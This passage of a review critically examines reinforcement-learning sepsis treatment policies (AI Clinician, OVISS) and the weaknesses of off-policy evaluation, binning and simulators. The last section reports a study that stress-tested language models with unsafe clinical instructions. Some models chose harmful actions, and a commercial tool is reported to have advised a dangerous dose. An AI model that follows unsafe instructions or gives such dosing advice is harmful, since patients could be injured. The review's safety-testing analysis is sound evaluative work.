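### Too much treatment for a patient who was recovering

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used the developers' code to replicate the AI Clinician on 20,090 stays. They looked for the system's most surprising advice, simulated what it predicted would happen next and had the results compared with the doctors' notes.

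One case that Ji and colleagues examined was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, a scan showed signs of fluid in her lungs. By hour 20 her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both fluids and vasopressors, and they used diuretics to remove the excess fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation. The learned policy would have restarted larger doses of fluids and vasopressors at hour 20. Ji and colleagues judge that this would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs and of fluid overload in general.

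Her state occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors' most common choice, made 161 times, was no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid, which is barely enough to keep the line open. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a combination doctors had chosen 6 times.

All six of those patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161. The policy therefore preferred the treatment with a 100% survival rate to the one with 92%. But if the true rate were 92% for both, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The AI Clinician's filter removed only treatments used fewer than five times, so it kept the one given to these six patients.

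Ji and colleagues found similar cases when they examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. On average, the data for each state contained 6.4 observations of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the doctors' usual choice. In 99 of these states the usual choice included no vasopressor, yet in 87 of those 99 the policy recommended one, often at a high dose. Together the 100 states made up about a quarter of the training data.

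In their second case, a man had collapsed because of a large lung tumour, and he died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations from his starting state, the model predicted that careful use of fluid and vasopressors would keep him alive for 90 days. The state did not include the cancer, so the model could not account for it.

### Patients who leave before the harm appears

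The simulations also contained a mistake directly relevant to delayed harm. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were still on a vasopressor at their last step, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge.

Ji and colleagues trace this partly to how the developers prepared the data. The code cut each record at 20 four-hour steps and attached the patient's 90-day outcome as the next event. A patient who was still critically ill at hour 80 therefore looked the same as one who had just been discharged. Because the model did not track how long a patient had been in intensive care, it treated the same jump to a final outcome as possible at any earlier step. The length of the steps may have contributed too, since a drug given briefly at the start of the last step counted as still running.

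A policy trained on such a model can choose high vasopressor doses without being penalized for most of their consequences. The simulated patient gets the drug and leaves, and the policy receives a reward of +100, so the model never simulates weaning her off the drug or what happens if her fingers lose their blood supply on day five. Developers of similar systems should mark records that stop early as unfinished and compare the lengths of simulated stays with real ones.

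### Advice that changes with the random seed

The same method applied to the same data can produce very different treatment recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, each with a different random start for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, compared with the 4% expected from choosing at random among 25 treatments. When they used 200 states, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

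They also ask how much dosing history the state should include. Predicting how a patient will respond to a vasopressor may require only the last dose, the total for the whole stay, or every dose. The answer depends on the clinical problem, and they recommend asking clinicians.

The finding that patients did best when their doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's was not reassuring either. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended dose for their own learned policy and got the same U-shaped curve, lowest where the gap was zero. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Healthier patients receive small doses and usually survive, and most of the recommended doses were also small, so the patients whose doses matched were mainly those who were less ill.

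The curves also differed between hospitals. Jeter and colleagues point out that Boston patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician advised had nearly twice the mortality. The same shortfall made no visible difference in the test hospitals.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's results by reweighting old records, but few of the records matched the learned policy. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman's test set, on average only 25 had received the policy's recommended treatment at every step. Those 25 stayed about 15 hours, compared with 52 for the whole group, so a harm that takes two days to develop could hardly show up among them. Relying on the patients who match a policy also makes giving no treatment look good, because patients who received no fluid or vasopressor at any step were at low risk to begin with. In the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of giving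 no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models its developers built.

A deeper obstacle may be that the records contain little for a policy to learn from, because doctors' doses varied only within a range where the differences hardly matter. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on 33,779 patients to forecast changes in the severity of sepsis over the next 6 to 18 hours. Including the treatments patients would receive barely improved the forecasts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might have made more use of the treatments. Their forecasts also stop at 18 hours, too early to rule out slower effects of fluid.

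### The developers' reply

Members of the original team tested safety directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that are dangerous in sepsis, then counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

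| Unsafe decision | When it counts (pressures in mm Hg) | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | 356 of 661 (54%) |
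| More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, fluid balance above 10 litres | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than the doctors in three of the scenarios. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. This partly answers the criticism from Jeter and colleagues, because the first row of the table covers leaving very low blood pressure untreated.

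Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a number they found by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. A hard limit, perhaps one that doctors could override, would have been the more natural choice for dangers that the team itself calls obvious.

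The comparison with doctors is also weaker evidence for the software than it appears. Doctors left more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure untreated, which suggests that they often had reasons the data did not include. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other respects, and they concede that some dying patients probably remained in the data despite their efforts to exclude them. They did not examine whether patients fared worse after the decisions they had labelled unsafe.

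Only the last scenario uses a running total, and its threshold is very high. The woman in the septic shock example needed a ventilator after three litres. The recommendation for Ji's surgical patient would also pass all four tests, because her blood pressure was not low, 848 ml over four hours is 212 ml an hour, and the vasopressor dose was a fifth of the maximum.

Festor and colleagues report that retraining hardly reduced the policy's estimated value, which fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. If the scale still runs from −100 to 100, then 99.5 means that almost every patient would live, and 0 means that half of the doctors' patients died. In the original Boston cohort, 18.9% died within 90 days. These estimates are too implausible to support the claim that making the policy safer hardly reduced its performance.

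### A narrower question: when to add vasopressin

Another group studied a much smaller decision, when to add a second vasopressor in septic shock. Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but trials have not established the best time to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin. The study covers 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. The system learned from 3,608 of them, and the main test used 10,217 patients from three outside databases.

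| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at that time | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at that time (mmol per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when treatment matched the rule as when it did not (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function were 0.47 times as high, and the odds of needing a ventilator did not differ. The analysis compares patients hour by hour, so 0.81 does not mean that 19% fewer patients would die.

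OVISS improves on the AI Clinician in several ways. It uses one-hour steps, and its main result concerns actual deaths instead of points. Its state includes all the fluid recorded since shock began, apart from transfusions and fluid given with medicines. Its single yes-or-no decision is also easier for a doctor to understand than 25 combinations of doses.

### What the reward and the 120-hour window leave out

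The exact reward is set out in The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive care research:

- minus 20 points for death, applied in the last hour of the record
- 1 point for each hour alive
- 3 points if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours
- 1 point if lactate falls over the next six hours
- 1 point if low blood pressure reaches 65 within four hours
- 1 point if the norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours

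The hourly points stop when the record ends, which happens when the patient recovers from shock, leaves intensive care or reaches 120 hours. The Bottom Line notes that a death can therefore score as well as a survival. A patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points, and one who dies after 44 hours also earns 24, which is 44 points for the hours survived minus a 20-point penalty for death. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the death scores higher, by about 23 points to 21.

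If a death is 120 hours away, discounting cuts its penalty from 20 points to 6. Two immediate improvements in the SOFA score would cancel the remaining penalty.

Several of the smaller rewards tend to favour vasopressin because of what they measure. The drug raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and each of these effects earns a point. The SOFA score rates circulation partly by the norepinephrine dose, so replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin can earn 3 more points even if the patient is no better. This may partly explain why the rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients. The reward does not count the drug's own harms, such as poor blood flow to the fingers or gut, unless they affect one of the listed measurements.

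The results depend on these choices. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted every component of the reward equally, or when they used two-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1, the value for no effect.

A death after the 120-hour window still counts if it happens during the same hospital stay, but the window leaves out how the rest of the treatment went. The rule advises only on starting vasopressin, not on the dose or when to stop, so it cannot limit a patient's total exposure. A patient who survives but loses several fingers would count as a success, and Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on survivors' long-term mental or physical condition.

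### Could something else explain the benefit?

Kalimouttou and colleagues made several checks for confounding. One was the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio gives an approximate risk ratio, here √0.81 = 0.90. Turning this upside down gives R = 1/0.90 = 1.11, and

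E = R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.11 + 0.35 = 1.46.

An unrecorded advantage could therefore explain the result if it were 1.46 times as common among patients whose care matched the rule and reduced the risk of death by the same factor. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker advantage could remove the statistical significance. The data omit the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess, and either could plausibly have an effect of this size.

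The team also added features of the hospital and intensive care unit to the model. With these included, the odds ratio at the Pittsburgh hospitals, which supplied most of the outside patients, was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. Kalimouttou and colleagues call this consistent with the main result. It does point the same way, but the interval includes 1, so it is also compatible with no benefit.

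Two further checks looked for effects that should not exist. Following the rule had no clear association with dying in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one, and a crude policy of starting vasopressin for everyone two hours into shock had no clear association with mortality. The odd-hour test can expose errors in the statistical methods, but it is little help with the main concern, which is that severity of illness may have distorted the real comparison. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours, so the test would find no association even if it had.

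The Bottom Line also notes that the learning method could, without penalty, recommend treatments that doctors had never used in a given situation. The AI Clinician raised a similar concern. Doctors' decisions often differed from the rule's recommendations. Among 2,362 patients whom both doctors and the rule would have started on vasopressin, only 338 (14%) started in the hour that the rule recommended.

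*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), praises the study's design and methods. It also points out that the two largest randomised trials of vasopressin, VASST and VANISH, found no survival benefit, and neither did a later meta-analysis. Those trials did not test the OVISS rule, so early use in selected patients might still help. But the rule selects 87% of patients, which makes the trial results harder to set aside.

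ESICM cites a 2023 study that also linked starting vasopressin at low norepinephrine doses with better survival. The study's data came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and OVISS used MIMIC-IV for one of its tests, so the two results are not fully independent.

In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS supports starting vasopressin early, as guidelines already recommend. She does not think it shows reinforcement learning making better decisions than clinicians, and she notes that many other variables could explain the difference in outcomes. Jason Lesnick, writing for emergency doctors, calls the study interesting but would not change his practice. Their caution seems right, because OVISS gives good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin but not enough evidence to follow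 its rule at the bedside without one.

### From intensive care to the emergency department

Many of the most important decisions in sepsis come before the patient reaches intensive care. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the AI Clinician to test whether emergency department data are adequate for such a model. The team included developers of both the AI Clinician and OVISS.

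The move is difficult because the AI Clinician uses 48 measurements to assign a patient to a state, and someone who arrived half an hour ago may have a recorded pulse and blood pressure but no urine total and few laboratory results. The software would have to fill the gaps with estimates, and the state might then describe a typical intensive care patient better than the patient being treated.

Cumulative harm can also depend on treatment given before the records begin. Kalimouttou and colleagues report that two of their four databases contain only intensive care data. A patient may already have received two litres of fluid or more in the emergency department. If nobody enters that fluid on admission, a system will start its running total at zero and count the third litre as the first.

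## Testing on past records and simulated patients

Most claims that a learned policy beats doctors, including the AI Clinician's score of 84.5, rely on off-policy evaluation, which scores a new policy on old records. These estimates can be wrong in several ways, and some of the errors hide harms that build up or appear late.

### Reweighting old records

Importance sampling gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. At each step the method divides the chance that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the chance that doctors would choose it. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay:

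w = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

Here π_e is the new policy being evaluated, π_b is the doctors' behaviour, and a_t and s_t are the treatment and state at step t. Suppose the new policy would choose the recorded treatment with probability 0.9 at each of three steps, and doctors choose it for 60%, 50% and 30% of similar patients. The ratios are 1.5, 1.8 and 3. Multiplied together, they give the patient a weight of 8.1.

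The records do not contain the doctors' probabilities, so developers have to estimate them with another model. Errors in that model multiply too, so an estimate that is 10% too low at each of 20 steps makes the final weight about eight times too large.

Most learned policies recommend exactly one treatment in each state, so the numerator of each ratio is 1 or 0, and a single disagreement with clinicians removes the patient from the calculation. If a policy agrees with clinicians 70% of the time at each of 20 steps, and the agreements are independent, it matches them throughout in 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, of stays, which is about 16 out of 20,000.

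| Agreement at each step | Stays left of 20,000 after 20 four-hour steps | Stays left after 80 one-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16 | 0 |
| 80% | 231 | 0 |
| 90% | 2,432 | 4 |
| 95% | 7,170 | 330 |

Both columns cover the same 80 hours. If two of the 16 patients in the first row died, the estimated death rate would be 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 38%.

In real records, agreement between a policy and the doctors is correlated from step to step and is most common in patients who are easy to treat and soon leave. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, which is as close to ordinary practice as a fixed rule can get. On average, only 167 of 3,855 patients had treatment that matched the policy at every step, and they stayed about 24 hours, less than half the usual time.

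### Weighted estimates and effective sample size

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each patient's result G by the weight w, adds up the products and divides by the number of patients. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

V = (w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n).

Suppose survival scores 100 and death scores 0. One of ten patients has a weight of 8 and survives. The other nine have a weight of 0.5 each, and six of them survive. The ordinary method gives (800 + 300)/10 = 110, which is above the maximum score. The weighted method gives 1,100/12.5 = 88. If the first patient had died, the weighted estimate would have been 24.

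The effective sample size measures this dependence on a few people:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

In the example, the effective sample size is 12.5²/66.25, or about 2.4, so the ten patients provide about as much information as two or three equally weighted ones. On Gottesman's sepsis data, the ordinary estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The team sees this as a reason to also distrust the weighted estimates from the same data, though they look reasonable.

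Developers can keep more patients in the calculation by blending the policy with the doctors' behaviour. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, evaluated each policy as if it followed the doctors 10% of the time. Each disagreement between the policy and the doctors then cuts a patient's weight by 90% instead of to zero. But the score measures the blended policy, and a hospital would install the unblended one.

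Confidence intervals also do not account for errors caused by missing information or limited follow-up. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applied weighted importance sampling to 6,928 patients and calculated an interval from 10,000 random resamplings of them. Resampling shows how much the estimate would vary with other patients of the same kind, but every resample has the same missing information and follow-up period.

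### How giving no drugs can score well

A hypothetical group of 1,000 patients shows how a dangerous policy can come out ahead of good care.

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 500 | 500 |
| Death rate with treatment | 5% | 30% |
| Death rate without treatment | 6% | 60% |
| Number whom doctors leave untreated | 400 | 10 |

Under the doctors' care, 182 of the 1,000 patients die (18.2%). A policy of never treating anyone matches the doctors' decisions for the 410 untreated patients, of whom 30 die (7.3%). The policy therefore seems to cut the death rate by more than half, but if a hospital adopted it, 330 of the 1,000 patients would die.

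Weighting corrects this if the state includes how ill each patient is. Each untreated patient with mild illness then counts 1.25 times and each one with severe illness 50 times, which gives the right total of 330 deaths. But the ten untreated patients with severe illness make up half the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 410 to 39. If doctors had treated all the severely ill patients, no weights could correct the estimate, and the policy's death rate would appear to be 6%.

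Gottesman compared four sepsis policies: the learned policy, the doctors' treatment, random treatment and no treatment. One weighted method ranked no treatment highest. A second method, which added a fitted model to steady the estimates, favoured the learned policy.

A newer method reverses the first ranking. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) accounts for treatments that the record does not show correctly. On sepsis data from the same Boston hospital, it scored always giving intravenous treatment at 62.1, a rule based on the SOFA score at 65.9 and never giving intravenous treatment at 68.6, where lower is better. This ranking makes more clinical sense, but it does not justify giving every patient fluid at every step, because a score based on organ failure may not capture the later harm of too much fluid.

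Random policies are a useful comparison for the same reason that the policy of never treating is. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment regimes, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Under some evaluation methods and rewards, random policies scored higher than trained ones.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the shortage of matching stays by learning from individual steps:

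1. For each recorded step, take the reward that followed.
2. Add the predicted value of the next state, assuming that the policy under evaluation chooses the treatment there.
3. Fit a model to these totals, then repeat with the new predictions until they settle.
4. Average the model's predictions over patients' first states, using the policy's own first choice.

This differs from Q-learning in step 2, because Q-learning assumes the best available treatment at the next step. In the earlier two-drug example, a policy of starting with B and then giving C has a value of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.65. Q-learning would assume D as the second drug and return 0.80, which is the value of a different policy.

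With a fitted model, a patient whose doctors departed from the policy on day two can still provide information about day one. But the developer has to trust the model, which produces an estimate even for treatments that nobody in the records received. These estimates can be far off. Gottesman's team used a model of the training data to estimate their policy's value and got about 70. With their reward and discount factor, a policy under which every patient survived would have scored about 51 for stays of average length.

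A worse shortcut is to take the score from the same model that chose the treatments. The score then inherits Q-learning's bias towards estimates that are too high by chance. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared this shortcut with FQE in about 450 training runs on stroke records. The shortcut gave values 5 to 131 times larger than FQE did.

Evaluating policies with two methods often shows how little can be concluded from the records. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* applied weighted importance sampling and FQE to policies from three learning techniques. All three policies gave more vasopressor at lower blood pressures, as a doctor would expect. But the estimates of their performance varied substantially and had overlapping confidence intervals, so the evaluation could not establish which policy was best.

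### Severity mistaken for benefit

Rhee's main experiment, on the choice of clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals, shows how a convincing advantage can disappear. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). FQE scored the learned policy higher than the doctors, and adding a penalty for early deterioration increased its lead.

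Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted:

final reward = −(actual disability − predicted disability)/6.

A patient with a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3 now adds 1/6 to the reward, whereas the raw score would have subtracted 3/6.

| Reward | Learned policy's lead over doctors | p-value |
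|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability and deterioration, both compared with predictions | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, compared with predictions | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The final outcome reflects how ill patients were on arrival, and the evaluation attributed some of the effect of that initial illness to treatment.

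This check is persuasive because a prediction made before treatment is the same whichever policy follows. Subtracting it should lower both policies' scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged, so if the gap closes, the evaluation was probably at fault. The three-month comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the subtraction, because the new reward also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. At one year, the only change to the final reward is what Rhee subtracts, and the lead disappears there too.

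The original lead of +0.0101 was also tiny. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167 in these units, so the lead was about 6% of a point. Its E-value, the measure of robustness to unrecorded factors that the OVISS team also used, was very high at 18.37, but Rhee calculated it with a non-standard formula that divides the lead by its standard error. Under that formula, a very small effect can score highly if the estimate is precise enough.

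Some confounding comes from decisions that the database does not explain. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) notes that sepsis doctors probably used information missing from MIMIC-III. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines decisions by doctors and families to move a dying patient to comfort care, when staff stop the vasopressor while the patient is getting worse. The records do not label these decisions, so a system that imitates the recorded treatment may learn to reduce the drug as patients deteriorate.

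This error can occur even when the system's doses closely match the recorded ones, so measuring the match will not expose it. A better test is to change one reading and see how the advice changes. When researchers raised lactate in otherwise unchanged records, one model lowered the vasopressor dose, contrary to guidelines.

The same test works for accumulated treatment. A designer can take one patient's record, keep every current reading the same and change the fluid already given from two litres to eight. If the recommendation stays the same across many such records, the system is probably ignoring the total given.

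### Time steps that reverse cause and effect

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning systems are designed for data at regular time steps. Researchers therefore sort records into equal intervals, or bins, and average the measurements and treatments in each. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found that 43 of 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare had altered the timing of their data in this or a similar way.

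The recommended way to bin data is to pair the treatment in each bin with the readings from the bin before. This prevents the system from using information that the doctor did not yet have, but it can also leave out the readings that prompted the treatment. Suppose a four-hour bin starts at noon. At 12:40 a patient's blood sugar jumps to 15 mmol per litre, and at 12:54 a nurse increases the insulin. The binned record pairs the higher dose with the morning's normal readings. The jump goes into the afternoon average, which the system treats as the result of the dose, so insulin seems to raise blood sugar.

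Frost and colleagues looked for this error in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. They found 41,391 cases in which staff responded to high blood sugar by increasing insulin or to low blood sugar by reducing or stopping it. The median response time was 14 minutes for high blood sugar and 8 minutes for low.

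More than 70% of the pairs fell inside a single bin because response times were short, and this reversed their apparent order. The proportion rose with bin width, since two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of sharing a one-hour bin and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour bin. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low blood sugar and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

To measure the effect on treatment, the team ran a trial in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. The trial used 30 virtual patients: 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. The team used 18 of them for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. The system could change the insulin rate only at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours.

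A deliberately imperfect controller stood in for a competent clinician and generated 10 million steps of data. Frost and colleagues then trained three learning algorithms on four versions of the same data: the original timing, a decision recorded every 10 minutes, two-hour bins and four-hour bins. They repeated each combination of algorithm and version 50 times.

With the original timing, the two algorithms that try to improve on past treatment, unlike the third, which only imitates it, clearly outperformed the controller. Every algorithm trained on four-hour bins did worse than the controller, and performance was up to 60% lower than with unprocessed data. Results with two-hour bins fell in between, but no algorithm beat the controller.

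FQE did not reveal the damage. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timing or 10-minute decisions, but on binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the systems achieved. This happened because the evaluation data contained the same false sequences as the training data. A team that had only the binned records could have taken its worst system into a clinical trial, sincerely believing that it worked well.

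These effects may be larger or smaller in hospitals. The simulated controller acted at random times, whereas nurses check unstable patients sooner, and the virtual patients had only a few measurements. Frost and colleagues also did not test the kind of algorithm the AI Clinician used, which first builds a model of how patients change. The reversed pairs, however, came from real records rather than simulated patients.

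The proposed remedy is to keep the original decision times and discount by elapsed time. If the next decision comes Δt time units later, the system multiplies its value by γ^Δt, so two hours bring the same discount whether they contain one decision or twelve.

### Does a shorter step help in sepsis?

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours in 18,377 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III. On a scale where survival earned 100 points and death none, the doctors scored 94.1. Sun and Tang converted each policy's doses so that they could also score it on data with a different step length from the one it was trained on. The table shows the weighted importance sampling results for policies trained with a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour.

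| Step used in training | Score on one-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample | Score on eight-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.1 (92.2–95.7) | 341 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.1 (92.5–96.0) | 327 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 92.7 (90.7–94.8) | 311 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) | 306 |

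Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall. But the evidence for an advantage over doctors is weak. The highest score, 97.6, has the smallest effective sample. Rhee suggests that importance sampling needs an effective sample of at least 10% of the patients, or about 276 of the roughly 2,760 stays in the test set. Only the eight-hour results meet that threshold, and in those results no policy clearly beats the doctors.

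On the eight-hour data, by contrast, FQE scores all four policies at 96.7, with intervals less than half a point wide. These intervals do not account for errors in the fitted model. For the one-hour policy on one-hour data, the FQE estimate of 94.38 even lies outside its own interval of 94.69 to 94.90.

Shorter steps preserve the order of events better, as Frost's experiment shows, but they also create more decisions at which a policy can differ from the doctors. An earlier sensitivity analysis, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare*, found that step length, input measurements, reward and random seed could each change a sepsis policy significantly. A developer should vary all of them before attributing a recommendation to the data.

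### What simulators can show about late harm

A simulator lets researchers treat the same virtual patient in two ways and see both outcomes, which no hospital record can provide. This is how Frost and colleagues could tell that fitted Q evaluation (FQE) was wrong. Researchers can also use simulators to test how a system handles delayed laboratory results, missed doses and gaps in the record without putting real patients at risk.

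Simulators contain only the harms that their builders included or that the underlying data recorded. Frost's simulated episodes last 48 hours, so they can show overlapping insulin doses causing low blood sugar the same afternoon, but not the eye and kidney damage caused by years of poorly controlled blood sugar. A simulator learned from hospital records also reproduces their errors, as when Ji's simulated patients left intensive care while still on vasopressors.

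Even when a simulator includes late harm, the scoring can give it very little weight. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates sepsis policies by simulated rewards, with a discount factor of 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects. If each step lasts four hours, as in most sepsis studies, an event one day away keeps 12% of its weight and an event three days away keeps 0.2%. A policy could therefore rank first in such a test even if it caused serious injuries on day four.

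Designers can make simulators more useful for this purpose by building in a known late harm. They could give virtual cancer patients a risk of heart failure that follows the 2003 doxorubicin curve, make the illness appear 18 months after treatment, and hide this rule from the learning system. They would then train the system twice, once on records that end after a year and once on records that last five years.

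If the system recommends a tenth dose only after training on the short records, the problem is that follow-up is too short. If it does so both times, the fault probably lies in the state, the reward or the learning method. The test shows whether a system can learn about this kind of harm, but it cannot estimate how often the harm occurs in real patients or reveal one that nobody has thought of.

### A checklist of tests

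*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. Many injuries in the harm table are irreversible but not immediate, so slow harm does not justify lighter testing. Rhee offers a six-step checklist for policies learned from records, which nobody has yet validated outside the Korean registry. The list below combines some of its steps with tests for cumulative and delayed harm.

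| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Report the effective sample size and how long the matching patients stayed | The result depends on a few short stays |
| Score random treatment and no treatment in the same way | The evaluation favours policies that match healthier patients |
| Compare weighted importance sampling with FQE | The advantage exists under only one method |
| Subtract the outcome predicted before treatment | The evaluation counts initial severity as benefit |
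| Retrain with other seeds, rewards and step lengths | The advice depends on an arbitrary design choice |
| Evaluate on records with their original timing | Binning has reversed or hidden events |
| Change only the accumulated dose in a patient's record | The system ignores past exposure |
| Delete treatment given at another hospital or in the emergency department | The system treats a missing total as zero |
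| Plant a late injury in a simulator | The system cannot learn delayed harm |
| Recalculate results with deaths and injuries after discharge | The apparent benefit ends or reverses later |
| Ask clinicians to review the most unusual recommendations | The state lacks something obvious at the bedside, such as terminal cancer |

A failure in any row is a reason to stop and find the cause. Passing is weaker evidence, especially in the row on later injuries, because a hospital's records may omit patients who fell ill elsewhere.

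### Testing language-model assistants

Importance sampling requires the probability that a policy will choose each treatment. A language model that answers in free text does not provide these probabilities in a usable form. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) addresses this by having the system select from a fixed set of treatments using an explicit formula. Developers can then apply off-policy evaluation, though the difficulties described above remain. The system writes its explanation only after selecting the treatment, so the wording cannot influence the choice. This also means that a doctor should not read the explanation as an account of how the system reached its advice.

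Most assistants do not work this way, and researchers usually test them with single questions. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues examined the drug advice of OpenEvidence, a search and decision-support tool whose maker claims that almost two thirds of American physicians use it. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), from the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, reports that the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply. These examples show that serious errors occur, but not how often.

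A much larger experiment tested whether models would follow unsafe instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, describes how a team led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave 20 openly available models 601 prepared cases and asked them to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. The models chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time. This fell to 10.1% when the researchers added a brief reminder to check or escalate unsafe requests. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models.

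The cases were built around unsafe instructions, so neither percentage is an injury rate. The finding on consistency matters more for repeated advice. When the team ran the same case ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of these groups of ten. A model that gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 5% of the time still has about a 60% chance of passing ten runs without an error.

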